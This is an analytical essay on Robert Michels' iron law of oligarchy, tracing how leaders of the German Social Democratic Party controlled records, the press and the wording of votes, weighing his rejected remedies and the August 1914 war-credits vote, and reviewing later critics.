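# Michels' iron law of oligarchy and the control of information in democratic organisations, from party newspapers to algorithms

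## Robert Michels, his party and his question

Robert Michels (1876–1936) was a German-born sociologist who argued that every organisation, however democratic its founding rules, comes under the lasting control of a few leaders. He set out this "iron law of oligarchy" in a 1911 book on political parties, taking most of his evidence from the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world. Much of his argument concerns how leaders control information. They keep the records, run the newspaper, know the rule book and word the motions, while ordinary members have neither the time nor the documents to check them. Parties, unions and clubs now do much of this work with software, so the old question of whether members can really run a large organisation now includes whether the new tools help them or their leaders.

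### Democracy, delegation and oligarchy

In a direct democracy the members decide each matter themselves, in a meeting or by a vote. In a representative democracy they elect people to decide for them, and keep the right to vote those people out. Members move from the first to the second by delegation, which means giving a few people the power to decide or act on behalf of all. A walking club can choose its next route by a show of hands if it has twelve members, but it needs a committee if it has twelve thousand.

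Michels measured organisations against direct democracy. Hugo Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), calls this standard "Rousseauian", after Rousseau, who argued that a people cannot hand its will over to representatives. The standard is so demanding that democracy fails it almost everywhere.

Oligarchy, from the Greek for rule by a few, means the lasting control of an organisation by a minority that gets its way even when the majority disagrees. By this definition, a committee that has sat for twenty years but does what most members want is not an oligarchy, though scholars still argue over where to draw the line. The rank and file are the members who hold no office.

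### From Marburg to Perugia

Michels came from a patrician Cologne family with German, French and Belgian roots. According to the encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert*, he studied in England, Paris, Munich, Leipzig and Halle, and became a socialist as a young lecturer at Marburg. He took part in the Social Democrats' congresses of 1903, 1904 and 1905, where it bothered him that the party's leader, August Bebel, talked of revolution while the party acted with great caution. The failure of the Ruhr miners' strike in 1905 made this contrast clearer to him. Michels grew close to the French and Italian syndicalists, who put their hopes in unions and strikes and distrusted parliaments. He left the German party in 1907 and the Italian Socialist Party a few months later.

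His socialism had already kept him from an academic career in Germany, where no university would let him qualify for a post. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, thought this disgraceful. He took Michels into his circle in Heidelberg, began publishing him in his journal in 1906 and made him co-editor in 1913. Meanwhile Michels had found a position at Turin, where he befriended Gaetano Mosca, the theorist of the "ruling class". The friendship with Weber ended over Michels' refusal to support Germany in the First World War. Michels moved to a chair in Basel in 1914, joined Mussolini's Fascist Party in the 1920s, became a professor at Perugia and died in Rome.

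Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), though otherwise critical, credits Michels with close knowledge of his party and its literature after five years as an active member. Drochon, drawing on later research into the Marburg branch, is more doubtful. The branch was small, and its members were mostly artisans and independent craftsmen, with a good number of printing workers who looked up to university men. Michels once stood for parliament in a rural constituency nearby, where the party wanted little more than a count of its supporters, and won 8.5% of the vote. Conditions in both places were unlike those in Berlin. In a December 1910 letter thanking Michels for an advance copy of the book, Weber similarly wrote that industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant than Michels supposed. Michels may therefore be generalising from a university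 town when he describes members as docile and reverent towards their leaders.

### The Social Democrats around 1910

The party was enormous for its time. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Socialism* (1910), a Berlin press cable from that September, it had 720,038 members, 82,642 of them women, after gaining more than 86,000 in a year, and it owned 76 daily newspapers. Two years later it had 970,112 members, according to another cable, the New Zealand Herald's *Socialists in Germany* (1912), and the historian Pierre Broué gives 1,085,905 for 1914. (Drochon's figure of three million members in 1911 cannot be right, and looks more like a count of voters.) The party won a third of the national vote in 1912, and on the eve of the war it held 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament, according to the reference work 1914-1918-online.

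Those seats brought no share in government. Nettl explains in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* (1965) that the Emperor's chancellor governed independently of the parties, which could obstruct his bills and bargain over them but had no prospect of office. The Social Democrats had also been outlawed from 1878 to 1890, and they still felt like outcasts long after the ban ended. They built a society of their own, with newspapers, publishing houses, insurance schemes, burial societies, travel clubs, theatres and taverns (Steenson, *Not One Man! Not One Penny!*). According to the Dominion's *Socialism in Germany* (1910), in a single year the party held 43,600 meetings and distributed 23 million pamphlets, and its members served prison terms totalling thirty-seven years.

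An operation on this scale needed staff. The best short series of figures is for the allied trade unions, where Guttsman counts 104 paid officials in 1898 and 677 in 1904. Union membership only doubled in those six years, so the number of officials per member more than tripled. The party had also begun to train its own officials. In *Oligarchy* (1970), a posthumous selection from his book, Michels describes the school that opened in Berlin in 1906 for people who wanted office in the party or the unions. Of 141 students he tallied in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement and 49 found jobs in it right after the course. The other 40 went back to manual work, some of them resentful.

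Formally, the annual congress stood above all these officials. Local members elected delegates, who debated and voted on policy. Michels scornfully reported that people already spoke of "congresses of the party officials", because so many delegates held paid posts, and that in some towns the local leaders took turns nominating one another. Nettl, who worked from the congress proceedings and the leaders' private papers, gives a more mixed account. Debate was free, the chairmen were lax about the rules of order, and as late as 1913 the radical Rosa Luxemburg could speak at length for a strongly worded motion on the mass strike. For most of the period almost any view could get into the party press, though the far left met some censorship there from 1911.

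Michels finished his book in 1910, before the curbs that would have best supported his argument. But Nettl also found increasing manoeuvring behind the scenes in the last years before the war, and an executive that claimed a right to keep its proceedings and correspondence secret. Members could argue about policy as much as they liked, but criticising how the leaders ran the organisation was close to taboo throughout. The few who did so were told they had no experience and did not know what they were talking about.

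### Why this party was the hard case

A few men ran Germany's conservative parties because the members believed in rank. We can therefore learn very little from such parties about organisation itself.

The Social Democrats believed in equality and had written it into their rules. All members had the same rights, any member could stand for any office, and the officials were in principle servants whom the members could dismiss at any moment. If a small group ruled even here, the cause presumably lay in something every organisation shares. Michels called the appearance of oligarchy inside revolutionary parties "a conclusive proof" of such tendencies in every human organisation that pursues definite ends.

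The party was a hard test of Michels' law because of its ideals, but a rather easy one in other respects, so "conclusive" is too strong. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* points to several conditions that favour oligarchy and are especially common in workers' organisations. A miner who has become a salaried secretary will not want to return to the pit, so he has strong reasons to keep his post. His members have had little schooling and have few ways of finding out what he does all day. An association of lawyers differs on all these points. Michels also let a single party stand for the rest. He still shared the Marxist view of history in which the German party, as the most advanced, showed the others their future. Drochon, following the political theorist David Beetham, thinks this led him to neglect how socialist parties elsewhere were developing. The German case can establish that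 egalitarian beliefs and rules do not by themselves prevent oligarchy, which is a serious result but much less than a law.

### The book and its author's later politics

Michels published the book in German in 1911 as *Zur Soziologie des Parteiwesens in der modernen Demokratie*, and Alfredo Polledro's Italian translation followed in 1912. Eden and Cedar Paul translated the Italian text into English as *Political Parties* (1915), which includes an added chapter on party life in wartime.

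Critics have held Michels' fascism against the book ever since. *The 'Iron Law of Oligarchy' and Political Parties* (2023), an article by the British socialist group Socialist Studies, cites it at the start as grounds for placing him in the third division of anti-Marxist writers. The fuller charge is that a man who declared the masses unfit to rule, and then joined a dictator's party, had been making excuses for dictatorship all along.

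The usual reply is that an argument should be judged separately from its author's later politics. Mussolini's career has no bearing on whether paid officials filled the German party's congresses in 1908. In the English edition, Michels also still wrote that we must choose democracy "as the least of evils".

I̶n general this reply is correct, but it assumes that the politics came afterwards.

Beetham, in *Michels and his Critics* (1981), argues that they were partly there already. On his reading, Michels had moved from revolutionary Marxism to elite theory, the school of Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, by the time he wrote the book. Beetham says the book therefore offers "a Right-wing answer to a Left-wing question". The question, which came from the revolutionary tradition, was why a party of revolution and equality had become cautious and top-heavy. Michels bases his answer partly on the nature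 of the crowd. He writes of the "incurable incompetence" of the mass and holds that human beings are predestined by nature to follow a guide.

However, Michels revised the book as his politics changed. Drochon compares the English edition with the second German edition of 1925 and finds that Michels removed two remedies he had once thought democracy would produce by itself: better-educated members who criticise and control their leaders, and competition among parties. He also shortened a fable in which the search for true democracy does good even though nobody ever finds it. These cuts suggest that the earlier book was not already a fascist one.

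Beetham's point is a reason to judge the book's claims separately. Anyone can test the claims about delegation, expert knowledge and control of the press on a union or a cooperative without holding any view about the psychology of crowds. The claims about an inborn need for leaders deserve much less trust, because Michels had thinner evidence for them and they fit his later politics best.

### Four powers over information

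Michels' leaders draw much of their strength from what they know and whom they can reach. To compare a party newspaper of 1910 with a membership app, it helps to divide control over information into four powers:

- Collecting the records. A club secretary who keeps the address list decides what goes into it, and whether someone who has stopped paying stays on it.
- Seeing the records. The treasurer shows the full accounts to the committee, and everyone else gets a single page at the annual meeting.
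- Addressing the members. The editor of a school parents' newsletter reaches every household, while a parent with a complaint reaches whoever happens to be standing at the gate.
- Wording the question. A chair who asks "Shall we approve the plan for the new clubhouse?" has left out the option of repairing the old one.

The same people need not hold all of these powers. In the German party before 1911, according to Nettl's evidence, the opposition could address the members fairly freely, in print and at local meetings, but it could not count on seeing the executive's papers. Michels describes how the early leagues of Italian farm workers spread the second power as widely as possible. Any member could inspect the accounts at any time, partly to prevent mistrust and partly so that every member would learn bookkeeping and be able to take over the leadership. In the large parties of his day, he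 writes, the rank and file had to make do with summary reports. He also noticed the fourth power, and lists an "often ambiguous manner of putting the question" when a vote is due among the tricks of experienced parliamentarians.

A data-driven management tool is software that records activity and uses the records to inform or make decisions. A union branch might, for example, adopt an app that logs who attends meetings and who opens which email, then suggests whom to invite to stand for the committee. An official in 1910 gained this knowledge over years of meetings and took it with him when he left. The app collects it in a few months. Whoever sets up the app can make the results visible to every member or only to the person with the administrator's password.

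## The argument of 1911, step by step

Michels' argument starts from the weakness of the single worker. A miner who bargains alone with a mine owner has no leverage. Workers gain strength by combining, but then they need rules, dues and people to look after both. Michels sided with the socialists against the anarchists on this point, and called organisation "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". But he argued that every step that makes an organisation more effective also shifts power from its members to the people who run it, even if nobody wants this.

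### What size rules out

Michels argues that a thousand people can hardly meet often enough to run a party, and that ten thousand cannot do it at all. No hall would hold them, and before loudspeakers no orator could make himself heard.

Michels gives no figures for time, but if every member spoke for two minutes, a meeting of 1,000 would last about 33 hours. A meeting of 10,000 would last about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour working days. The German party's 720,038 members in 1910 would have needed about 1,000 days of non-stop speaking.

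The cost in members' time rises faster still, because everybody else has to sit and listen. A thousand people at a 33-hour meeting use up some 33,000 hours between them, and ten thousand people at a 333-hour meeting use up 3.3 million. Ten times the members means a hundred times the cost. (The organisation scholars Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, write that the difficulty of finding times and places to meet grows "exponentially". With a fixed speaking time it grows with the square of the membership, which is bad enough.)

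Members can avoid much of this by splitting into groups of fifty, which can all meet on the same evening and finish in 100 minutes. Groups of this size may also decide better. Michels (1914), in *Les Partis Politiques*, the French edition of his book, remarks that huge meetings approve by acclamation resolutions that the same people would reject in sections of fifty. But a union of 10,000 would then have two hundred separate answers, which somebody has to combine. If each group sends one delegate to report for two minutes, the union has two hundred delegates, and their reports take six hours and forty minutes, so they fit into one long day.

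An organisation also has work to do between meetings. Michels says that if Peter wrongs Paul, the whole membership cannot hurry over to investigate. Someone must answer letters and pay the printer.

The arithmetic is a very good reason for delegation, but it has no bearing on how long the same two hundred people should keep the job. Michels needs the remaining steps of his argument to address that.

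### How delegates become experts

At first, the members control their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a candidate for leader needed four-fifths of the votes. Before opening wage talks, the leader also needed written authority signed by every member. In the early English unions, members often took turns as delegates or drew lots.

These safeguards have drawbacks. Tolbert and Hiatt quote the sociologist James Coleman's point that if a group can act only when everyone agrees, each member has a veto and the group can do nothing. One farm worker who is absent or unwilling to agree can hold up the wage talks for the whole league. Drawing lots works only while any member could do the job, and a union that has agreements with forty employers needs somebody who knows what is in them.

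So the unions began to choose officials for their knowledge. By the time Michels was writing, candidates for a union secretaryship had to sit an examination in legal matters and letter-writing. The sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies wanted the Social Democrats to examine their parliamentary candidates as well. The economist Heinrich Herkner predicted that the large unions would have to recruit educated outsiders, just as the employers' associations already recruited university men.

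Michels counts 141 students at the party school in Berlin, probably the total for its first five courses, since the first three had only 31, 33 and 26. About seven in ten already worked for the movement or went straight into a post in it. The school gave preference to existing officials, so the party was spending money to widen a gap between officials and ordinary members that it had never meant to create. A similar school in Milan had 202 pupils in 1908, more than half of them working men. Many pupils had come out of personal interest or in the hope of a well-paid private job. The governors then decided to abolish the diploma and add a course reserved for people who worked for labour organisations or firmly intended to.

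The farm workers' leagues had trained possible successors by leaving their accounts open to every member. The Berlin school took about thirty people a year from a party of several hundred thousand. Michels would say that the leagues could do this because they were small and their books were simple. He is probably right that a national party's books were too complex for this method, but a large organisation could still teach far more than thirty people a year, and he never seriously considers what would happen if it did.

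Meanwhile the party's work becomes more specialised. In the early days of German socialism the local party agent, the *Vertrauensmann* or "trusted man", kept his ordinary job and lived like his workmates. His successor was a full-time official who handled one part of the party's business while colleagues handled the rest. Members with ordinary jobs could no longer follow all of it.

As a result, leaders become indispensable, meaning that the party cannot replace them quickly because only they have the needed knowledge and skill. A deputy who has spent ten years on tax bills understands taxation, and nobody else in the party does. Members may find that he has drifted away from everything they believe in, but they still hesitate to dismiss him because they would need a substitute right away. Michels calls indispensability the leader's principal source of power, and he points out that the members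 created it themselves by electing the leader to the post where he learned all this. Tolbert and Hiatt add that the knowledge builds up with time in office, so a leader becomes harder to replace every year.

### Office by custom, and the threat to resign

A delegate elected for a particular purpose slowly comes to hold the post for life, though nobody changes the rules. After several terms, he regards the office as his own, and his comrades regard a challenge to him as an insult.

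A leader who is challenged can offer to resign. Ferdinand Lassalle, who led the General Association of German Workers, did this in 1864 when a member, Vahlteich, proposed changing its rules. Lassalle told the association to protect him from such friction or find another president, and it expelled Vahlteich. An offer to resign looks like deference to the members, but it also forces them, at a moment the leader has chosen, to imagine the organisation without him.

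Michels' best example comes from Italy. In May 1906, twenty-four of the twenty-seven socialist deputies resigned their seats because the rank and file supported the general strike and they did not. All but three were re-elected, and returned to parliament with a fresh mandate for the view that the party's members had rejected.

Michels treats this as an oligarchic manoeuvre presented as democratic. The manoeuvre also depended on the party's structure, which he describes as a pyramid. Socialist voters form the base. Above them are the enrolled members, who number between a tenth and a thirtieth of the voters, then the members who regularly attend meetings, then the officials, and at the top an executive committee of half a dozen.

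On Michels' ratios, a constituency with 30,000 socialist voters has between 1,000 and 3,000 party members. He gives no figure for attendance, but if one member in ten comes to meetings, between 100 and 300 people are in the room. A majority is then between 51 and 151 people, or at most about one voter in two hundred. The Italian deputies had quarrelled with the members, the second layer of the pyramid, and they appealed to the voters at the bottom, who were ten to thirty times as numerous and knew much less about the quarrel. One could defend the deputies on the ground that far more people had a say in the by-elections than in any party meeting.

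Michels' ratios do not fit his own main example very well. The German party won about 4.25 million votes in 1912 and had 970,112 members. Even without counting women, who could join the party but not vote, it had roughly one member for every five voters. The second layer of the German pyramid was therefore much broader than he allows, though these figures do not show how many members came to meetings.

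Money strengthens whoever controls it. Until 1906 German deputies received no state allowance, so the party paid them, and a deputy who broke with it lost his income. According to Michels, the leadership also threatened to give neither a man nor a penny to the campaigns of candidates it disliked, even if the local members trusted them. The French socialists tried the reverse arrangement. Their deputies had a state salary of 15,000 francs and were supposed to pay 3,000 of it to the party. By 1910 these contributions made up more than half of the party's income (67,250 of 128,000 francs), so the party had to treat its deputies with some care.

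### How leaders control information

Most of the chain runs through the four powers over information: collecting records, seeing them, addressing the members and wording the question.

The first two mostly change hands without a struggle. Officials collect the records because keeping them is their job. As the business grows, members make do with summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. Congresses refer all important matters to committees that meet in private. This is mostly a way to save time, and Michels says it happens without any particular change in the rules.

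Sometimes, though, officials had an obvious interest in privacy. In 1892 the German party congress spent hours on a proposal that no party employee should earn more than 2,500 marks a year. Two years later another congress considered raising the pay of the two party secretaries to 300 marks a month, and the proposers had to withdraw the idea after an inconclusive vote. Later the employees managed to get the whole subject moved from the public congress to the press commissions, which discussed it behind closed doors. Members were still as suspicious of high salaries as before, but they could no longer follow the discussion. Michels gives this move as one of two reasons why the German movement had come to pay its staff well. The other was that it had grown richer.

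The press matters most for the third power. A party newspaper reached more members every morning than the best orator reached in a month, and Michels insists that the leaders always controlled it, never the rank and file. Leaders used it to make their names known, attack opponents and stir up public feeling. In France, Italy and England, where party organisation was weak, leaders signed their articles, and readers of the Paris *Socialiste* noticed a piece because it had Jules Guesde's name under it in large letters. In Germany, leading articles were usually unsigned, and readers took the writer's "we" to mean the party.

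Party leaders also used their control of the press to restrict where other people could publish. The German party forbade its members to write for capitalist newspapers. Its leaders disliked privately funded socialist periodicals because the executive had no hold over them. They pressed colleagues whom they suspected of rebellion to give up independent journals and write for the official ones. Michels thinks suspicion explains much of this. The ban on writing for capitalist newspapers also had a respectable reason, since those papers were hostile and a socialist who wrote for them helped to sell them.

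Nettl's evidence that almost any opinion could get into the party press before 1911 is a difficulty for this part of the argument. For most of the period, the German leaders owned newspapers but did little to shut out their opponents, so Michels was describing a power that they had but largely did not use.

Speech was the other way to reach members. Michels says crowds admire a speaker's voice and jokes and hardly notice the content. As evidence that ambitious workers knew this, he reports that students at Ruskin College, Oxford, went on strike in March 1909 because they wanted more practice in oratory and less sociology and logic. He seems to have got the story backwards. The students struck in support of the principal, Dennis Hird, who taught sociology and was being forced out by the college.

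The fourth power belongs to people who know the rules of debate. Socialist deputies learned in parliament how to time a motion, interpret a standing order and keep an awkward subject off the agenda, and they used these skills in party meetings. If a branch wants to condemn its deputy for voting for a budget, an experienced chairman can first call a vote on an amendment that "regrets the circumstances" of the budget. Most people can support that, and once it passes, he rules the matter closed. Michels adds that a deputy reporting on a technical question can draw so many distinctions that only he can follow them. Michels thinks the effect on the members is the same whether or not the deputy does this on purpose.

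### Closing ranks, and growing cautious

Michels concedes that constant quarrels among leaders limit their power. A democratic party cannot do without leaders, but it can change them. In Michels' account, an old leader is usually threatened by a younger one who has found a popular cause. When old leaders give way to the members, they are mostly trying to keep such a rival from winning them over first.

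Leaders can also absorb their rivals. The German party and union leaders distrusted the Young Socialist movement, but found that they could not suppress it and put themselves at its head. They set up a central committee with four members from the party executive, four from the unions and four from the Young Socialists, so the party and unions together could outvote the Young Socialists eight to four. The organisers justified this by saying that young people could not choose their leaders wisely. Michels found this amusing, since party leaders would never have accepted the same argument about workers and the vote.

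Ordinary members helped to keep newcomers out. In some German branches, a man who had carried a party card for eight or ten years still counted as a "young" member. The leaders stood together against the rank and file, and Michels claims that they always won if they stayed united. The Ruhr miners' strike of 1905 looks like a counterexample, because the men walked out against their leaders' wishes. Michels replies that the leaders had spent months threatening the coal owners with a strike, so the miners believed that they had approval. That may well be true of the Ruhr, but his theory will be hard to refute if revolts against leaders can be explained as misunderstandings.

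The last step is goal displacement, in which preserving the organisation and its leaders' posts replaces the organisation's stated aims. As Michels put it, organisation turns from a means into an end. The German party had newspapers, buildings, savings and thousands of jobs, and older members remembered from the years of the ban that the government could seize or close nearly all of it in a week. The officials had the most to lose. In a passage that Tolbert and Hiatt quote, Michels writes that for such leaders "loss of their positions would be a financial disaster". Jacobin rejects much of his theory but accepts that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working-class, and that the party makes them relatively well off while the wider hierarchy stays the same.

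The members had something to lose as well. Some socialists wanted the party to pay benefits such as funeral grants because the unions did. Michels expected this to bring in hundreds of thousands of people and many more officials, but he left open whether it would strengthen the party against the state. Someone who joined for the funeral grant presumably would not want the party to risk its funds on an uprising.

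### Technical and psychological causes

Michels gives two kinds of explanation, and they are worth keeping apart because they lead to different conclusions about what anyone can do.

The technical causes are size, the need for quick decisions, the division of labour and the expert knowledge it produces. They would operate even among people who were all equally clever and modest. The psychological causes depend on what people are like. Among members, Michels lists gratitude to old leaders, hero worship, and relief that someone else will do the work. Among leaders, he describes how years in office change a person, and he titles one chapter "Le Parti c'est Moi", after the remark about the state attributed to Louis XIV.

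Michels finds "the principal cause of oligarchy" in "the technical indispensability of leadership", leaving aside the leaders' habit of banding together, the gratitude of the led and the passivity of the masses. Leaders first appear spontaneously and work unpaid in their spare time. They then become professionals and finally become impossible to remove, and this change in their position changes their character.

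He does not keep strictly to this ranking. A page later he describes the technical necessities themselves as the "psychology of organization", and soon after he says the mass is incompetent by nature. Indispensability also has a psychological side, since he admits it may be "real or supposed". Lassalle's threat would have worked just as well if the association could easily have replaced him, provided nobody believed it could.

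His first critics asked whether any of this could change. The economist Konrad Schmidt thought the German party already had enough means of control to keep its leaders subordinate. Konrad Haenisch, a Marxist, conceded that the party was an oligarchy but blamed class society, with its badly educated workers and its wide gap between manual and mental labour. If he was right, oligarchy would fade under socialism. Michels answered that a socialist society would still need specialists, so it would still have leaders whom the others could not check.

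Haenisch has a better case than Michels allows if we consider only the technical argument. If leaders rule because they know things that members do not, then their power depends on how hard those things are to find out. Michels partly admits this at the end of the book, where he says that wider education makes people better able to control their leaders and that the great task of social education is to raise the intellectual level of the masses. The problem is incurable only if the psychological argument holds, and that argument is the weaker of the two.

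### Four remedies he rejected

Michels devotes one part of the book to four attempts to limit the power of leaders, and he thinks all of them fail.

The referendum was the most obvious, because it lets all the members decide without gathering in one hall. Socialists had argued about it for years. *The Shortest Way to Democracy* (Rubinelli, 2025) describes the dispute at the 1896 London congress of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties. Sidney and Beatrice Webb and George Bernard Shaw defended parliaments, expertise and leadership, while radicals from the Social Democratic Federation and the Independent Labour Party wanted what they called real democracy.

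Michels thought socialist parties had used referendums rarely and with poor results. He argued that members lacked the time and knowledge to judge the questions, and he liked Eduard Bernstein's joke that the citizen of the future would find so many of them on his desk every Sunday that he would soon lose interest. A ballot was also too slow for a party in a fight. Above all, the leaders would write the question, and if they wrote it ambiguously they could interpret the answer as well. He recalled that Napoleon III had built a dictatorship on plebiscites. The objection about wording is the strongest, but it applies only where leaders alone control the wording. Some unions have since let members put questions to a vote themselves, and have used referendums to restrain their leaders.

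Renunciation means that leaders give up comfort and live like the people they lead, as Russian students did in the 1870s when they went to live among the peasants. In western Europe it mostly meant low pay. In 1885 the Berlin socialists stayed out of the elections to the Prussian parliament partly because its members received 15 marks a day, which might have turned them into bourgeois. One German union voted to pay its official by the hour at the going rate for his trade.

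Michels considers low pay for leaders unfair, since socialists especially should pay for work at its value, and also useless. A badly paid leader is easier to corrupt. Low pay also puts off possible successors, and he reports that in France, where it was the rule, the unions sent the same delegates to congress year after year. He does not claim that high pay solves the problem, because a rich party can attract ambitious people and keep them obedient. His argument about indispensability is another reason to doubt that low pay would work, since a badly paid secretary still knows where all the files are.

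Syndicalism was the remedy closest to Michels' own past. The syndicalists blamed parliament for corrupting socialist leaders and wanted workers to rely on their unions and on the strike. Michels replied that unions have officials too, and that a strike requires speed and secrecy, so it gives its leaders more power than an election campaign would. The syndicalists also tended to rely on a bold minority to lead the rest. Michels thought that the further they moved working-class politics from parliament into the unions, the more likely they were to produce an oligarchy of their own.

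The anarchists came closest to escaping oligarchy, since they refused to set up a fixed organisation. Michels grants that they had no regular leaders, but he thinks this explains why they had almost no political influence. They still had famous speakers and writers, who held their followers through personality, with no rules to restrain them. As soon as anarchists joined together to get something done, he expects, they would come under the rule of a few like everyone else.

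Each of the four remedies removes only one source of the leaders' power, which is the basis of most of Michels' objections. A referendum leaves the leaders with their knowledge and their control over the wording of the question, and low pay leaves them in control of the files. He never examines what would happen if an organisation combined several remedies, such as open accounts, short terms of office and ballots that members could start themselves.

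### The vote of August 1914

In 1871 Wilhelm Liebknecht greeted the new German Empire with the slogan "For this system, not one man and not one penny!" On 4 August 1914 his party's deputies voted for the credits the government needed to fight the First World War. According to Steenson, the vote shocked socialists abroad and surprised most German officials.

The way the decision was made fits Michels' argument closely. The deputies met in private the day before the vote and, without consulting the party's members, decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the war. The next day the fourteen kept to party discipline and voted with the rest. One of them, the party's co-chairman Hugo Haase, even read out the statement explaining the party's support.

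Michels had long expected something of the kind. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* mentions that as early as 1907 he had written about the gap between the party's radical language and its actual policy on war. In the wartime chapter of the English edition, he presented the vote as confirmation of the book. A party that opposed the war could expect the police to close its newspapers, seize its funds and arrest its officials. By voting for the credits, the party kept all three, which on his reading was goal displacement on the largest possible scale.

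But there are other explanations, and some of them fit the facts at least as well.

One objection is that the members could not have decided in any case. La Chesnais (1915), in *The Socialist Party in the Reichstag and the Declaration of War*, devotes a chapter to the state of siege under which the August session took place. The state of siege allowed the military authorities to ban meetings and newspapers. Michels had written that a referendum on an imminent war would be impossible because the state would prevent it by force. If the members could not have voted, the absence of a vote is weak evidence about the leaders' attitude to them.

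Many members may also have agreed with the decision. Hundreds of thousands had joined the party's peace demonstrations in late July, but by August Russia had mobilised, and German socialists had hated the Tsar's government for decades. Some supporters of the war came from the party's left. Lewis, in *World War I SPD left's dirty secret*, describes a group around the magazine *Die Glocke*, founded in 1915, that made a socialist case for the German war effort. Konrad Haenisch, one of its leading figures, had earlier conceded to Michels that the party was an oligarchy. The vote would count as oligarchy only if the leaders had prevailed against the majority, and nobody knows what the majority wanted.

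The most serious problem for Michels' reading is that almost every socialist party supported its government when the war broke out, as Broué notes in *The German Revolution*. The French party did so although it had few paid officials and little money, and a French socialist had told Michels that suspicion of leaders ran through it from top to bottom. If a heavy bureaucracy caused the German vote, the French should have voted differently. Fear of invasion and loyalty to the nation, present in both countries, explain the similarity more easily. Broué also warns against treating the later split in the socialist movement as foreseeable, and the same caution applies to reading the vote back into a book of 1911.

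According to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties*, wartime governments wanted broad majorities and tried to win over the parties of the lower classes by promising reforms, often a wider franchise. German socialists had campaigned for years against Prussia's unequal franchise. A leader could have voted for the war credits in the hope of getting something for the members in return, whatever he thought about the party's buildings.

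Later events support Michels better than the vote does. *German Social Democracy During the War* (Bevan, 1919) follows the party from the outbreak of war to November 1917, as its anti-war minority grew steadily. Karl Liebknecht, Wilhelm's son, was the only deputy to vote against new credits in December 1914, but twenty voted against them a year later. In 1916 the majority expelled the dissenters from the parliamentary group. That October the executive also took control of *Vorwärts*, the party's main newspaper, whose editors had criticised its war policy. The leaders were now using the power over the press that they had mostly held in reserve before 1911. The party still split in April 1917, when the opposition founded its own.

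## What would count as oligarchy, and what would refute the law

Whether the vote of August 1914 confirmed Michels' law depends on what the law is, which Michels left unclear. He never defined oligarchy, and the political scientist Gordon Hands, in *Roberto Michels and the Study of Political Parties* (1971), found the phrase "iron law of oligarchy" only once in Michels' book, in a chapter title. English readers know the slogan as "who says organisation, says oligarchy", but Drochon points out that in the original German, organisation implies only a tendency to oligarchy. A single large and democratic union would refute the English version, while the German version would be consistent with several such unions, as long as most organisations tended towards oligarchy.

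### Three claims under one name

C. W. Cassinelli complained in *The Law of Oligarchy* (1953) that people had rushed to attack or defend the law without trying to understand it. Michels, he found, used the word oligarchy in five senses without separating them. Three of them matter most:

- Leaders exist. In any organisation, a minority does the directing.
- Leaders escape control. The members below them cannot check what they do.
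- Leaders act against their members' interests. They exploit the organisation for their own benefit.

Cassinelli's main objection was that Michels moves from lack of control to exploitation without saying so. Suppose a union has had the same general secretary for twenty years. This shows that the union has a leader, but to show that she has escaped control, we would need to know what happened when members tried to overrule her or vote her out. Even if they failed every time, she may have been winning the pay rises they wanted. Exploitation does not prove lack of control either, because members can freely re-elect a treasurer who is robbing them, especially if he keeps the books and can hide the theft.

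Most of Michels' evidence shows that leaders exist, and much of it shows that they were secure in their posts. He offers much less evidence that they harmed members. The claim that leaders exist is close to a truism for any organisation too large to meet in one room. The claim that leaders control the organisation is more useful because it could turn out to be false. An organisation with thousands of members would count against it if, over many years, the members regularly overruled or replaced leaders who wanted to stay. The claim that secure leaders act against members' interests would fail wherever leaders whom nobody could remove still served those interests.

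### Objections to the chain

Cassinelli objects to the last step in Michels' chain, where secure leaders start to serve themselves. That step needs its own evidence, and Max Weber had already found a weakness in the evidence Michels offered. Michels assumed that power makes people conservative, and Weber replied in his 1910 letter that the Jacobins had held power too. Drochon infers that a party's leaders can be more radical than its members. He reports that the German rank and file mostly wanted better living conditions and that the party's turn from revolution to reform suited them. If so, the leaders' caution was at least partly a response to the members, and Michels' best example of goal displacement becomes much weaker. But the officials also had jobs to protect, and the two motives seem hard to separate because both would lead to caution.

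Weber also doubted that domination runs in only one direction. A shoemaker dominates his customer because he knows how to make boots, but the customer also dominates the shoemaker because he pays for them. Party members likewise have power over their leaders because they pay dues and vote. The comparison weakens the idea of indispensability less than Weber thought, because the customer can go to another shop, while a German socialist in 1910 had no second socialist party to join.

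In *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, May (1965) argued that Michels' book presents organisation and democracy as compatible, although most readers think it sets them against each other. Michels does write that democracy is "inconceivable without organization". But Hands calls May's interpretation ingenious and tortuous, because it depends largely on reading "democracy" as "socialism" throughout, and Hands is probably right.

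Still, the point is a good objection to Michels. His argument begins with a small group of equals who lose power as their numbers grow. (Cassinelli thought such a group had to have fewer than 1,000 members.) But many parties begin with a famous founder and a few followers, and Drochon notes that growth and formal rules may then bring more people into the decisions. The German socialists, for example, went from Lassalle's association, which expelled a critic at his urging, to annual congresses with free debate.

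Hands himself provides some support for this, citing H. A. Turner's research on British unions. Most of them grew out of organising drives by individual leaders such as John Burns and Ben Tillett, followed by mergers. Only the older cotton unions and the miners' union grew from small local groups, roughly as Michels describes, and these were the ones that kept a decentralised, federal structure. So Michels' starting point is far from universal, and organisations that do start that way may not become centralised.

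The step from size to bureaucracy is also weaker than it looks. Hands quotes Nettl's estimate that the German party had fewer than a hundred full-time paid staff in 1912, or less than one for every 9,700 members. The estimate presumably leaves out the people who worked for the party's dozens of newspapers. Hands also cites a study of British union officers by Clegg, Killick and Adams, who found that each union came to regard its own ratio of officials to members as natural and resisted changing it even when circumstances changed. A thousand extra members evidently do not require a fixed number of extra officials. Some delegation is still necessary, because none of this changes how many people can take part in a meeting.

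Hands suggests that a government is democratic if its structure ensures that its policies follow the citizens' wishes. Delegation can meet this standard, so anyone who accepts it has no reason to count delegation itself as a loss of democracy. Michels would then have to show that elections, congresses and recall fail to keep policy in line with what members want, which is much harder than showing that members do not govern directly.

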